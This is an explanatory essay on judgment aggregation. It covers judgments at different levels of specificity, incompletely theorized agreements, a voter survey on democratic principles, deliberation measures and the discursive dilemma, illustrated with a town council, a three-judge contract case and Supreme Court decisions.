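# Aggregating judgments given at different levels of specificity

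## General and specific judgments: the basic terms

Judgment aggregation combines several people's judgments on connected questions into one set of judgments for the group. Juries, committees, expert panels, electorates and courts with several judges all do it. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, traces the present field to work by the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager on how courts with several judges reach verdicts.

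Aggregating judgments is difficult partly because people can judge the same matter at several levels of specificity. A town considering a new road can ask its residents whether to build it, which route it should take, whether it would relieve traffic in the centre, or whether the town should build roads wherever traffic is bad. A resident who has thought the matter through will give consistent answers, but the town's combined answers may still be inconsistent. Some residents may also answer only one of the questions, and not the same one as their neighbours.

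### The terms, with one small example

Suppose a council of three, Ada, Ben and Cora, decides for the town. The town can afford at most one road, and the land allows only two routes, along the river or over the hill.

A *proposition* is a statement that a person or a group can accept or reject. The council example uses three propositions, "the town should build the road" (Build), "the town should build the road along the river" (River) and "the town should build the road over the hill" (Hill). List adopts the standard reading, on which accepting a proposition means believing that it is true, though he allows that it could also mean wanting it to be true.

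The *agenda* is the set of propositions the group judges, together with their negations. The council's agenda has six entries: Build, River, Hill, not-Build, not-River and not-Hill. A councillor's *judgment set* contains all the propositions on the agenda that they accept. Ada, who wants the river road, has the judgment set {Build, River, not-Hill}.

A judgment set is *consistent* if all the propositions in it can be true together. It is *complete* if it contains, for each proposition on the agenda, either that proposition or its negation. Ada's set is both. The set {Build} is consistent but incomplete, because it doesn't settle the route. The set {Build, not-River, not-Hill} is complete but inconsistent, because it accepts the road but rejects both routes. Three yes-or-no answers can be combined in eight ways. Given the facts about money and land, only three of these combinations are consistent: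 a river road, a hill road, and no road.

Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, separates the propositions up for judgment from the constraints that every judgment set must respect. One constraint on the council is that only two routes exist. If Cora is allowed to dispute this, say because she believes there is a tunnel, then "only two routes exist" goes on the agenda as a proposition. She can then reject it, and accept a road while rejecting both routes, without contradicting herself.

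A *profile* is the list of all individuals' judgment sets. Here is one, with the majority's answers underneath:

| | Build | River | Hill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | yes | yes | no |
| Ben | yes | yes | no |
| Cora | no | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

An *aggregation rule* is a function that turns each profile into a judgment set for the group. The word "each" matters. Every councillor has three consistent and complete judgment sets to choose from, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible profiles, and the rule has to give a result for all of them, not only for the one that turns up on the night. In symbols, with X for the agenda and J₁, …, Jₙ for the judgment sets of n people, majority voting is the rule

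F(J₁, …, Jₙ) = {p in X : more than n/2 of the sets J₁, …, Jₙ contain p}.

For the profile in the table, it yields {Build, River, not-Hill}, which is consistent and complete. A unanimity rule, under which the group accepts only what everybody accepts, yields {not-Hill} for the same profile, so the council rules out one route and settles nothing else. A rule that always copies Cora's judgment set, which the theory calls a dictatorship, yields a decision to build no road.

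### Specificity as entailment

One proposition entails another if the first cannot be true while the second is false. Proposition p is *more specific* than q, and q is *more general* than p, if p entails q but q does not entail p. River is more specific than Build, because if a town should build the road along the river, it should build the road, but the reverse does not follow. The philosopher John Searle used the same one-way test in 1959 for terms such as "scarlet" and "red", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates*.

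The test gives no ranking for many pairs of propositions. River does not entail Hill and Hill does not entail River, so neither is more specific. Two such propositions need not be on the same level. Searle proposed roughly that two terms under a common heading are on the same level if neither is more specific than the other, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. "Red" and "buttercup", a shade of yellow, meet his condition, although "buttercup" is plainly the narrower term. The council would have the same problem with "over the hill" and "along the river, with two lanes and a stone bridge". Entailment determines which of two propositions is more specific, when either is, but whoever draws up the agenda still has to decide what counts as a level.

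### Rules, reasons and finer answers

People speak of "general" and "specific" views in at least three settings, and the entailments differ from one to the next.

| Relation | Example | What entails what |
|---|---|---|
| A general rule and its instances | "Build roads wherever traffic is bad"; "build this road" | The rule entails the instance, if the case falls under the rule |
| Premises and the conclusion they settle | "It would relieve the centre" and "the town can afford it"; "build this road" | The premises entail the conclusion together, and neither does so alone |
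| A coarse answer and the finer answers under it | "Build this road"; "build it along the river" | Each finer answer entails the coarse one |

A general rule yields a judgment about a specific case only when combined with facts about that case. "Build roads wherever traffic is bad" implies that a road should be built here only if traffic is bad here, and two councillors who share the rule can disagree about the traffic. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Universalism in ethics* (1998), Kant went further and held that principles cannot entail their determinate applications, because applying a principle takes judgment and there can be no complete rules for judgment.

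Even when one judgment strictly entails another, the entailment order can conflict with the everyday meaning of "general". In *The issue of generality in ethics*, van der Steen and Musschenga (1992) borrow two principles from R. M. Hare: "never kill people", and "never kill people" with exceptions for self-defence, adultery and judicial execution. Both are universal in form, since neither mentions a particular person, time or place. The first is more general in the everyday sense because it covers more cases. It also entails the second, at least if the second is silent about the exceptions. If the second permits those killings, the two principles contradict each other. By the entailment test, the first principle is the more specific proposition, because it commits whoever accepts it to more. It is safest to read "general" in "general rule" as "covering many cases" and to keep "more general"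 and "more specific" for the entailment relation.

van der Steen and Musschenga add a complication that matters once anyone starts counting votes. A person who thinks killing wrong except under certain conditions can put this in two ways: accept "killing is wrong" and let the exceptions override it when they come up, or accept only the longer principle with the exceptions written in. On their account the two formulations are logically equivalent. Yet if a pollster asks for a yes or no to the short sentence, a person who thinks in the first way will say yes, and one who thinks in the second way may well say no, although they agree about every case.

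A proposition is a premise if it serves as a reason, and it need not be broader or narrower than the conclusion. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, a city council deciding about a bridge may ask its members whether they favour it and also for their grounds, such as its economic and environmental effects or its cost. Suppose the road council agrees that the town should build the road if and only if it would relieve the centre and the town can afford it. A councillor who accepts both premises must accept Build. But a councillor who rejects Build and accepts that the road would relieve the centre must conclude that the town cannot afford it, which means inferring a supposed premise from the supposed conclusion. Both inferences are valid, which is why Slavkovik insists that nobody can identify the premises by inspecting the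 agenda and that someone has to stipulate them.

Much of the theory therefore drops the distinction between premises and conclusions and concerns only whether the whole judgment set is consistent. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, defends this as simpler for a general theory because sorting propositions into the two groups can be tricky, but he concedes that it may be a questionable simplification in law. A court owes the parties its reasons as well as its verdict, so it cannot easily ignore the difference between them.

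The relation between a coarse answer and its finer answers is the tidiest of the three, and philosophers have studied it closely. They call the coarse property a "determinable" (colour, say) and the finer ones "determinates" (red, blue). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, determinates at the same level normally exclude each other, and anything that has the determinable must have some determinate at every level below it. A coloured thing must be some particular colour, and a red thing some particular shade of red. Similarly, if the town builds the road, it must run somewhere, and it cannot take both routes. Whether finer answers exclude each other depends on the case, though, since a sauce can be both sweet and sour, and a richer town could build two roads.

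An actual road must have a route, but a person can believe that the town needs a road without having a view about where it should go. If Ben holds this position, he accepts Build but neither River nor Hill, so his judgment set is incomplete but not irrational.

Another kind of specificity passes the entailment test without being a finer answer. "Build the road and extend the library" entails Build and is not entailed by it, but it does not narrow the choice of route. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Determinables and Determinates* draws the same contrast between being in Chicago and being happy and in Chicago, where the added detail has nothing to do with location. A *package* is a combination of positions on several issues, offered or chosen as a whole. Packages raise their own problems because a person can accept one for the sake of the road and only tolerate the library.

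### Complete answers that clash, and answers with no common question

Two different things can go wrong when a group judges at several levels. The first is that voting on each proposition separately can produce contradictory results, even when every member submits a complete and consistent judgment set. For example, a council can vote for a road and against every route. This is one form of what the literature calls the discursive dilemma. The formal theory mostly studies groups of this sort, and Slavkovik notes that its models typically accept only complete and consistent judgment sets.

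The second arises when people answer at different levels, so they have no common question on which their answers can be counted. Suppose the council had invited letters instead of holding a vote. Ada writes "take the river route", Ben writes "build the road", and Cora writes "keep lorries away from the school". A clerk can infer some answers that the writers did not state. Ada's letter entails a yes to Build, because a specific answer can entail a more general one. The reverse does not hold, so Ben's letter entails neither yes nor no to River. Cora's may entail nothing about the road until someone establishes where the lorries would go. A clerk who records Ben as a no on River because he did not mention it attributes to him a judgment he never gave.

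Expert panels produce the same pattern. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, four medical experts advise on which of four vaccines, A to D, are effective in people over 65. Two say that A and B are. The third says that D is and A is not. The fourth says that A is, and that if B is effective then C is too. Three experts therefore judge A effective and one disagrees, while only one gives a judgment on D. No expert says that C is effective, but this follows from the first two experts' judgment that B is effective, combined with the fourth expert's conditional.

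Computer scientists have studied such inputs under the name belief merging. According to Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, judgment aggregation starts from a fixed agenda on which each person has a judgment, whereas belief merging takes in all the beliefs each source holds.

### Why a single yes-or-no question is safe

If the council votes only on Build, neither trouble can occur. *Complexities of Majority Voting* states that any two majorities of the same voters overlap. If Build and not-Build both had majorities, at least one councillor would therefore have accepted both, which no consistent councillor does. With an even number of voters, the result may be a tie. Mongin points out that majority voting then leaves the group's judgment set incomplete but not contradictory. There are also no letters to interpret, because everyone has faced the same question. However, the council loses detail,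 since a yes from a councillor who wants the river road looks just like a yes from one who wants the hill road.

Majority votes on unconnected questions cannot contradict each other. If the council votes on the road and on the library's opening hours, any combination of results can be true together. Two connected propositions are also safe. Every councillor who accepts River also accepts Build, so a majority for River guarantees a majority for Build. List explains that contradiction becomes possible once the agenda contains three or more propositions that cannot all be true together, although any smaller selection of them can. Build, not-River and not-Hill are one such set. Any two of the three majorities must share a voter, but no voter has to belong to all three.

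## How people's general and specific judgments come apart

Even before anyone combines their judgments, members of a group may agree on a principle but disagree about the cases under it, or agree on a case but disagree about the principle behind it. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Sunstein (1994) calls both of these *incompletely theorized agreements*. He thinks people rarely theorize a subject completely, which in his sense means accepting a general theory and the steps leading from it to a concrete conclusion.

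### Agreement on a principle and agreement on a case

Sunstein's example of the first kind comes from the laws that set up large regulatory agencies. Legislators could agree that regulation should be "feasible" or "reasonable", or should leave "a margin of safety", without agreeing on what these terms required in practice. They left that to people who had taken no part in the agreement. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) also treats agreement on abstract formulas such as "freedom of speech" as crucial to making constitutions. People who would reject each other's detailed proposals can sign such a text, and the dispute returns when somebody has to apply it.

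The seven members of the United States Sentencing Commission, who had to write guidelines for punishing crimes, agreed on the sentences without agreeing on what punishment is for. Some people urged the commission to rank crimes by how much punishment they deserved, but its members disagreed about the ranking. Others urged it to choose the sentences that would deter crime at an acceptable cost, but nobody had evidence linking small changes in a sentence to the amount of crime prevented. The commission adopted neither theory. It based the guidelines mainly on the average sentences that judges had passed, and gave modest, specific reasons wherever it departed from them.

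Sunstein prefers this second kind for courts. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes how people who disagree on an abstraction can move to a more specific level. He favors this strategy partly because judges have many cases to decide, little time, and colleagues who don't share their first principles. He also argues that when a court avoids large theories, the losers "lose a decision, but not the world", because no judge has declared their deepest convictions inadmissible and they may win the next case. And he distrusts the theories themselves, because someone who explains all of free-speech law by autonomy, or all of property law by efficiency, will miss values that show up only in the details of a dispute. A legal culture that had permanently settled its theory of equality would also find it hard to reconsider whether discrimination by age or disability resembles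 discrimination by race.

Several of these reasons apply to judges more than to voters. Sunstein himself sees no presumption against arguing from grand theories in democratic politics.

The main objection is that people can agree on a bad result, and that by refusing to reason at a more general level they lose the usual way of noticing it. Sunstein concedes much of this. He grants that people raise the level of abstraction to expose bias, confusion or inconsistency, and that the commission's averages may have carried over ignorance or prejudice from earlier sentences. Suppose judges had punished one group more harshly than another for the same offence. The averages would have preserved some of that harshness, and a critic would need a principle such as "like offences deserve like sentences" to explain why that was wrong.

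Sunstein's partial reply is that a judge who decides a new case by analogy with an old one must give a reason that covers both. Reasoning from cases therefore always involves some low-level principle, and that principle exposes some inconsistencies. This works for neighbouring cases but less well across distant areas of law, where Sunstein accepts that inconsistencies will persist.

### Voters on democracy and its applications

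Whether people agree more readily on cases than on principles is an empirical question, and Sunstein doesn't claim that they always do. He notes that the philosopher John Rawls was more interested in the opposite situation, where people agree on abstractions but disagree on particulars. Prothro and Grigg (1960), in *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, found this pattern among voters in two American university towns, Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida.

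They drew a random sample of one per cent of the registered voters in each town. Interviewers first read out five general statements: that democracy is the best form of government, that voters should choose officials by majority, that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence policy, and that minorities should be free both to criticise majority decisions and to try to win a majority over. Between 94.7 and 98.0 per cent agreed with each. The interviewers then asked about ten specific propositions. Prothro and Grigg thought the general statements implied an answer to each one. None of the ten drew the same answer from as many as 90 per cent of the voters. The table paraphrases six of them.

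| Specific proposition | Answer that follows, according to Prothro and Grigg | Where a majority answered otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Only taxpayers should vote in a city referendum on tax-supported projects | no | both towns |
| Only well-informed people should vote in a city referendum | no | Tallahassee |
| The American Medical Association may try to get doctors to vote as a bloc | yes | both towns |
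| A Communist may give a speech in favour of Communism | yes | Tallahassee |
| The city should bar Communists from running for mayor | no | both towns |
| A speaker may attack churches and religion | yes | neither town |

Some of the same people must have accepted a general principle and a specific view that conflicts with it. Among highly educated voters in Tallahassee, 81.5 per cent wanted to restrict the referendum to taxpayers. If 94.7 per cent of them accepted the principle of equal influence, which is the lowest rate found for any general statement, then at least 94.7 + 81.5 − 100 = 76.2 per cent held both views.

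The figures are more than sixty years old, and the answers about Communists in particular reflect their time. However, Prothro and Grigg chose a sample that made agreement easier to find, with only registered voters and an unusually large share of educated ones. Education had the largest effect on the answers, and the effect remained when they controlled for town and income. Even so, the highly educated were closer to an even split than to full agreement on five of the ten propositions in both towns.

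### Contradiction, exception or a difference of meaning

A voter may accept that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence policy but also want only taxpayers to vote on tax-supported projects. She may be contradicting herself, have an unstated exception in mind, or understand "an equal chance to influence policy" differently from the researchers. A group that wants to count her judgment has to know which explanation is right, because that determines which answer it should count.

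Prothro and Grigg argue that voters' general and specific answers contradict each other. They reason that if every citizen should have an equal chance to influence policy, people who pay no tax should have a vote in a referendum on tax-supported projects, because they are citizens and the referendum decides policy. They say education has its effect because educated voters better understand what the principles imply. In support, they point out that educated voters were the least willing to restrict the vote to the well-informed, although they were the least likely to be excluded by such a rule. If a voter is contradicting herself, her judgment set is inconsistent, and neither answer should count as it stands. Anyone who keeps one answer and drops the other decides for her. The remedy is to show her both answers and let her withdraw one.

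The taxpayer question fits the second reading better. In both towns, large majorities of the most educated voters favoured the restriction, and they were also the most likely to see what the principle implied. Prothro and Grigg grant that the restriction may be good policy and that cities often apply it. They object only that it contradicts the principle, which was worded without qualification. But people often state a principle briefly and leave the exceptions for later, as in van der Steen and Musschenga's example about killing. On this reading, a voter's specific answer should count wherever she has given one, and her principle serves as a default for cases nobody has asked her about.

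Always favouring the specific answer can be a mistake, though. In Tallahassee, 42.0 per cent said that a Black citizen should not be allowed to run for mayor. Minority rights exist to protect people whom the majority would like to exclude, so a voter who treats this as an exception defeats their purpose. A reasonable test is whether the voter would write the exception into the principle and accept it for every similar group, including her own.

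The question about doctors is the clearest case of a possible difference in meaning. Prothro and Grigg reasoned that an equal chance to influence policy includes the right of a professional association to organise its members' votes. Someone else could argue from the same principle that bloc voting gives doctors more than an equal chance, and so answer no without inconsistency. Prothro and Grigg report that their wording conveyed common meanings in a trial run, although it brought out different attitudes in different people. If the meanings did differ, the nearly unanimous answers to the general statements did not show agreement on one proposition and should not be added together. The specific questions leave less room for interpretation, so their answers are safer to count until somebody rewrites the general question.

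Each of the three readings is probably true of some voters on some questions. Yes-or-no answers at each level cannot show which one applies, but a follow-up question about the conflict often could. Specific answers also do not always predict what people will do in an actual case. A few months before the survey, a Black candidate had campaigned for mayor in Tallahassee, and white residents did not try to obstruct him.

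### Spurious unanimity

Agreement on a specific decision can hide a conflict too. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cora all vote to build the road. Ada wants fewer cars in the town centre and believes the road will take them away. Ben, who keeps a shop there, wants more cars and believes the road will bring them in. Cora expects no effect on traffic and wants the construction jobs. Ada's and Ben's beliefs about the road cannot both be true. Mongin calls it *spurious unanimity* when everyone accepts a conclusion for reasons that contradict one another.

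Mongin (2012) argues in *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory* that people must make factual judgments before they can form a preference, so a theory that looks only at the final preference leaves out part of what they think. If three council members vote for a road but disagree about what it will do, a clerk who records only their votes will report full agreement. If the council also voted on the reasons, it might reject every one of them while still wanting the road, which is a form of the discursive dilemma.

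Unanimity can be genuine even when people have different reasons. In one of Sunstein's examples, people support protecting endangered species because they feel obligations to nature, value ecological stability, or think an obscure species might yield a medicine. These reasons can all be sound, so the agreement can last without anyone being mistaken. Ada's and Ben's reasons cannot both be sound. A reliable traffic forecast would undermine at least one of them, and perhaps change that person's vote.

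The council has good grounds for treating the decision as authorised, because each councillor chose the road in light of their own beliefs and nobody was outvoted. Setting the vote aside would mean telling three willing people that they did not really agree. But the vote is a poor reason to think the decision is correct, because at least one councillor is relying on a false belief. It also settles nothing beyond the road, since Ada and Ben will disagree as soon as someone proposes closing the centre to cars. If a forecast is cheap, the council should get one before it builds.

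Sunstein's defence of agreement on particulars requires people to share both a result and a low-level explanation for it. Ada and Ben share no such explanation, so the defence does not cover their case. The case for binding is stronger when the conflict concerns values. For example, some judges might uphold a precedent because they think it was rightly decided, and others because they think courts should respect even wrong precedents. No forecast would settle that disagreement, and the court still has to decide.

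### Whether deliberation brings the levels into line

If the councillors discussed their reasons before voting, Ada and Ben might discover that they disagree about the traffic. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) tests whether organised discussion makes people's reasons and choices match more closely. Its measure, the Deliberative Reason Index, compares how far people agree on considerations with how far they agree on options.

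Each participant sorts some 20 to 40 statements about the issue from "most agree" to "most disagree", and ranks a short list of options, usually fewer than ten. For every pair of participants, the researchers calculate one correlation between their answers on the considerations and another between their rankings of the options. A correlation of 1 means that two people put everything in the same order, 0 that their orders are unrelated, and −1 that one order is the reverse of the other. In the version that Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gives, with c for the first correlation, p for the second and m for the number of pairs,

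DRI = 1 − (2/m) × (the sum of |c − p| over all pairs).

With invented figures for the council, the calculation runs as follows.

| Pair | Considerations (c) | Options (p) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada and Ben | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Ada and Cora | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Ben and Cora | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

The gaps for the three pairs add up to 0.9, so the index is 1 − (2/3) × 0.9 = 0.4. Ada and Cora lower the index because they disagree about what to do much more than we would expect from their views on the considerations.

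Agreement alone does not raise the index. Two people who disagree on the considerations and disagree equally on the options have a gap of zero. A group whose members all ranked the options identically while their considerations were unrelated would score −1, so the index can detect the kind of agreement Ada and Ben reached. It cannot show whether anyone's reasoning is sound, because if every participant reversed their ranking of the options, each correlation between rankings would stay the same, and so would the index. A high score means that the members connect considerations to options in a similar way, but they may all be making the same mistake.

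The largest rise occurred in a citizens' jury of twelve people in Far North Queensland, who considered what to do about a rough road through the Daintree rainforest. Their options ranged from surfacing it with bitumen to closing it and restoring the land. The index rose from −0.07 before the discussion to 0.49 afterwards. At first, the jurors agreed fairly well on the considerations but not on the options, a mismatch that Niemeyer and colleagues attribute to misleading claims by both environmental and development interests. After the discussion, the jurors' specific choices reflected views they had already largely shared, which is a reason to be wary of counting specific answers collected during a heated campaign.

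The index rose in 16 of 19 forums, with an estimated average gain of 0.113, based on 387 participants. Participants' age, sex and education made little difference. Taking the survey twice does not seem to explain the gain. In a Swedish study, the index rose from 0.34 to 0.53 in one deliberating group and from 0.43 to 0.67 in another, but fell from 0.40 to 0.28 in a control group that only answered the questions. In a second such study, on genome editing, the index rose by 0.13 in the deliberating group and by 0.02 in the control group. In 1,980 runs with groups of five language-model agents, Flechtner found a gain of only about 0.029, even with detailed instructions on how to deliberate, compared with 0.099 in human assemblies on the same topics.

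How the organisers prepared a group mattered more than how long it met. Some forums began with little more than introductions, while in others the participants first worked out their own rules for the discussion. Groups that set their own rules tended to score higher, especially on complex issues. Niemeyer and colleagues drew all their cases from Western countries, and their analysis included only about half of the forum participants. Scores can also change when participants leave. In one forum on climate change, the firmest sceptics left once they realised that their views would not prevail, and the index improved after they had gone.

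## The discursive dilemma

Discussion can bring each member's reasons and choices into line without making the group coherent. The standard example is a court.

### The three-judge contract case

A plaintiff claims that a defendant broke a contract. Under a simplified version of contract law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. All three judges accept this rule, but they disagree about the two issues.

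| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge's row is consistent, but the majority's is not. The court has accepted everything the law requires for liability but voted that the defendant is not liable. This can happen because the two premises have different majorities. Judges 1 and 2 believe there was a contract, while Judges 1 and 3 believe there was a breach. Only Judge 1 believes both, so only one of the three judges votes for liability.

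A *discursive dilemma* occurs when majority votes on connected propositions yield an inconsistent group judgment even though each voter is consistent. The court can avoid the contradiction by voting on fewer questions. Under a *premise-based procedure*, the judges vote on the contract and the breach and derive the verdict from those votes, so the defendant is liable. Under a *conclusion-based procedure*, they vote only on liability, and the defendant is not liable. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, point out that the court could also keep the majority's verdict on liability and overrule the majority on one of the premises. Each option disregards the majority's view on at least one question. List and Pettit therefore see a choice between following the members' votes on each question and holding a rational view overall.

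### From a puzzle about courts to a general one

Mongin traces the underlying idea to the French mathematician Condorcet. In 1785, Condorcet broke a voter's ranking of candidates into propositions such as "A is preferable to B", and observed that the propositions with majority support could form an "inconsistent system". In 1952, another French mathematician, Guilbaud, extended the analysis from preferences to opinions of all kinds. According to List, Vacca published an example similar to the legal one in 1921.

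Kornhauser and Sager (1986), whose work started the present literature, complained that theories of judging in appeal courts ignored the fact that it is a group process. Kornhauser named the puzzle the "doctrinal paradox" in 1992, and it became central to the pair's *The One and the Many* (1993). List credits the contract case to the 1986 article, but Mongin considers that the wrong reference and says the example came late in Kornhauser and Sager's joint work. In his account, they invented it because the real cases they had examined were too complicated to look paradoxical.

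For Kornhauser and Sager, the paradox was that two respectable ways of counting the same judges' votes could give opposite verdicts. Their version of the table, in *The Many as One* (2004), has both a Y and an N in the court's box for liability. In 1993 they suggested that the judges discuss which method suits the case and then choose one by a "metavote".

In 2001, the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that any group that bases its judgments on reasons can face this problem, which he named the "discursive dilemma". List and Pettit then redefined it as a contradiction within one set of judgments rather than a conflict between two methods. They treated the legal rule as another proposition for the judges to vote on. The court in the example would unanimously accept "the defendant is liable if and only if there was a contract and a breach", and would accept by majority "there was a contract",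 "there was a breach" and "the defendant is not liable". These four propositions cannot all be true, regardless of which ones are premises.

List gives an example that involves no legal doctrine. A government considers three propositions: that it can afford a budget deficit, that if it can afford one it should spend more on health care, and that it should spend more on health care. A third of its members accept all three, another third accept only the first, and the rest accept only the second. Two-thirds therefore accept each of the first two propositions, but two-thirds reject the third, even though it follows from the first two.

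The general definition let List and Pettit prove a theorem about a whole class of aggregation rules, including majority voting. Mongin has a reservation about applying this definition to courts, which cannot easily ignore the difference between reasons and verdicts. He also doubts that a legal doctrine is a proposition like the others, since it may be closer to a command, and he doubts that judges should decide on it by the same vote as the issues. These objections matter less for a government or town council whose members have a list of connected questions and no agreed order for answering them.

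### Two cases from the United States Supreme Court

Suppose a litigant must show both that she filed her claim on time and that a constitutional violation occurred. According to *Precedent-Based Voting Paradox* (2010), she can win on each issue and still lose the case. Something similar happened in Arizona v. Fulminante (1991), although one justice's vote changed the outcome in that case.

Oreste Fulminante, in prison for another crime, confessed to a murder to a fellow prisoner. The prisoner was a paid informant who had offered to protect him from other inmates if he told the truth. Five justices held that Fulminante should have a new trial only if the confession was coerced and its use at his trial was not harmless. The other four thought coercion alone was enough, but they also believed the use of the confession was not harmless.

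| Justices | Coerced? | Harmful? | New trial, on their own view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, Marshall, Blackmun, Stevens | yes | yes | yes |
| Scalia | yes | no | no |
| Kennedy | no | yes | no |
| Rehnquist, O'Connor | no | no | no |
| Souter | no | no view given | no |
| Majority | yes (5–4) | yes (5–3) | no (4–5) |

Fulminante got his new trial. Justice Kennedy did not believe that the informant had coerced the confession, but he accepted the majority's finding on that point to give the Arizona court a clear mandate. His vote made the outcome match the majorities on the two issues.

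The Court did the reverse in National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater Transfer (1949), accepting a conclusion after rejecting both grounds for it. The case is the main example in Hitt's *Measuring Precedent in a Judicial Hierarchy* (2016). A company from the District of Columbia, which is not a state, wanted to sue a Virginia business in federal court. It could do so if the Constitution already allowed such suits, or if Congress had the power to allow them. Two justices accepted only the first ground, three accepted only the second, and four accepted neither. The Court rejected the first ground by seven to two and the second by six to three, but allowed the suit by five to four. Either ground would have been sufficient, so the contradiction differs in form from the one in the contract case.

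### A rule and its instances

The dilemma can also arise when people judge several cases and a rule that covers them. Suppose a trade union, a church and an animal-rights group each ask the town council for permission to march through the centre. Ada would refuse the union, Ben the church, and Cora the animal-rights group.

| | Allow the union | Allow the church | Allow the animal-rights group | Allow all of them |
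|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | no | yes | yes | no |
| Ben | yes | no | yes | no |
| Cora | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each march passes by two votes to one, but all three councillors reject the rule "allow all of them". In the contract case, at least one judge agreed with everything the premises implied, whereas here nobody does. If the councillors decide case by case, they adopt a policy that none of them supports. They could vote on the rule first and reject it unanimously, but there would still be no majority for refusing any particular march.

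The contradiction depends on the rule covering only these three marches. If the councillors had rejected "allow every peaceful march" instead, they could have granted the same permits without contradiction, because they might still want to refuse a fourth march.

List and Pettit describe a workplace with the same pattern of votes. Three employees who own their company are considering whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss of pay. Each employee rejects a different condition, so all three vote against the sacrifice, even though a majority accepts each condition.

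The unanimous vote deserves more weight in the workplace than on the council. The councillors all reject the rule, but if the council allows all three marches, each of them gets the decision they wanted in two cases out of three. The employees have only one decision to make, and each of them thinks buying the guard would be a mistake. An employee who thinks the guard would not work has no more reason to buy it because the danger is serious.

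### How often to expect a clash

With two premises, a clash occurs when more than half the group accept the first, more than half accept the second, and fewer than half accept both. List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, calculates how likely this is if people form their judgments independently. Each person can accept both premises, only the first, only the second, or neither, so three people can combine their judgments in 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 ways. Only six of these produce a clash, and they are the contract case with the judges in each possible order. If all 64 are equally likely, the probability of a clash is 6/64, or about 9 per cent.

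The result for larger groups depends heavily on how opinions are distributed. The first column gives the percentage chance that a person accepts both premises, only the first, only the second, or neither.

| Both / first / second / neither | 3 people | 101 people | 1,001 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 9% | 25% | 25% |
| 30 / 25 / 25 / 20 | 11% | 71% | over 99% |
| 49 / 20 / 20 / 11 | 12% | 58% | 74% |
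| 55 / 20 / 20 / 5 | 13% | 16% | under 1% |

In a large group, the share of people who hold each view comes close to its probability. In the second row, about 55 per cent will accept each premise but only 30 per cent will accept both, so a clash is nearly certain. In the last row, a majority accepts both premises, so the clash disappears. In the first row, each premise has an even chance of winning a majority, however large the group, and both win one a quarter of the time.

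Clashes become more likely as the number of premises grows. Suppose 80 per cent of people accept each of four premises, and each person's answers are independent of one another. About 41 per cent (0.8⁴) will accept all four. The probability of a clash is about 28 per cent in a group of three and 97 per cent in a group of 101, and it approaches certainty as the group grows. *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* (List 2006) gives the general condition. For k premises, a large group will almost certainly face a clash if support for each premise lies between one half and the kth root of one half, which is about 71 per cent for two premises, 79 per cent for three and 84 per cent for four. If most people reject even one premise, a clash is unlikely, because both the group and most of its members will reject the conclusion.

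These figures rely on each person's answers being independent of one another. If instead the same 80 per cent of people accept all four premises and the rest reject all four, the conclusion has 80 per cent support and no clash occurs. In a large group, it doesn't take much correlation to prevent the clash. If some people give one answer to all four questions, with an 80 per cent chance that it is "yes", and everyone else judges each premise separately, the share who accept all four passes one half once the first sort make up about 23 per cent of the group. Correlation can also reduce support for the conclusion. If everyone who objects has exactly one objection, each premise keeps its 80 per cent support but only 20 per cent accept all four.

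Predicting a clash requires knowing how many people accept all the premises together, which separate totals for each premise do not show. A proposal that people judge by their loyalty to its sponsor should cause fewer clashes than one that raises unrelated questions of cost, law and engineering.

List also compares the dilemma with the better-known case where majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If every combination of individual views is equally likely, then in large groups the probability of such a cycle among three candidates approaches about 9 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for a clash with two premises. He adds that these figures do not show how often clashes occur in practice.

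In the best count from a real court, Hitt identified 146 Supreme Court decisions between 1946 and 2010 in which a majority rejected every rationale for the judgment, as in Tidewater. Such decisions make up roughly 2 per cent of the 7,417 precedents he analysed, but about 11 per cent of those in which the Court used its power of judicial review against Congress. He first picked out decisions without a majority opinion that showed signs of disagreement on more than one dimension, and law students then read the opinions. His figure probably underestimates how often the justices' views clash, because his definition leaves out cases like Fulminante, where both issues had majorities and a judge changed his vote. Even so, 2 per cent is far below the simplest model's 25 per cent. Many cases depend on a single issue, and a justice's answers to different issues are unlikely to be independent.

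Evidence from large electorates is scarcer. List cites a study by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker of three environmental measures on the 1990 California ballot. Voters passed two and rejected the third, although fewer than 6 per cent of the sampled voters had chosen that combination. No contradiction resulted, because voters did not vote on the combination as a whole. If they had, they would presumably have rejected it.

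### Whether a group needs to be consistent

One could object that the dilemma needs no solution, because a court has no mind and "the court believes" is only shorthand for what its judges believe. Each judge in the contract case is consistent, and two of them can believe there was a contract while two believe there was a breach and only one believes both. On this view, the contradiction appears only when someone treats three separate head counts as one person's opinions.

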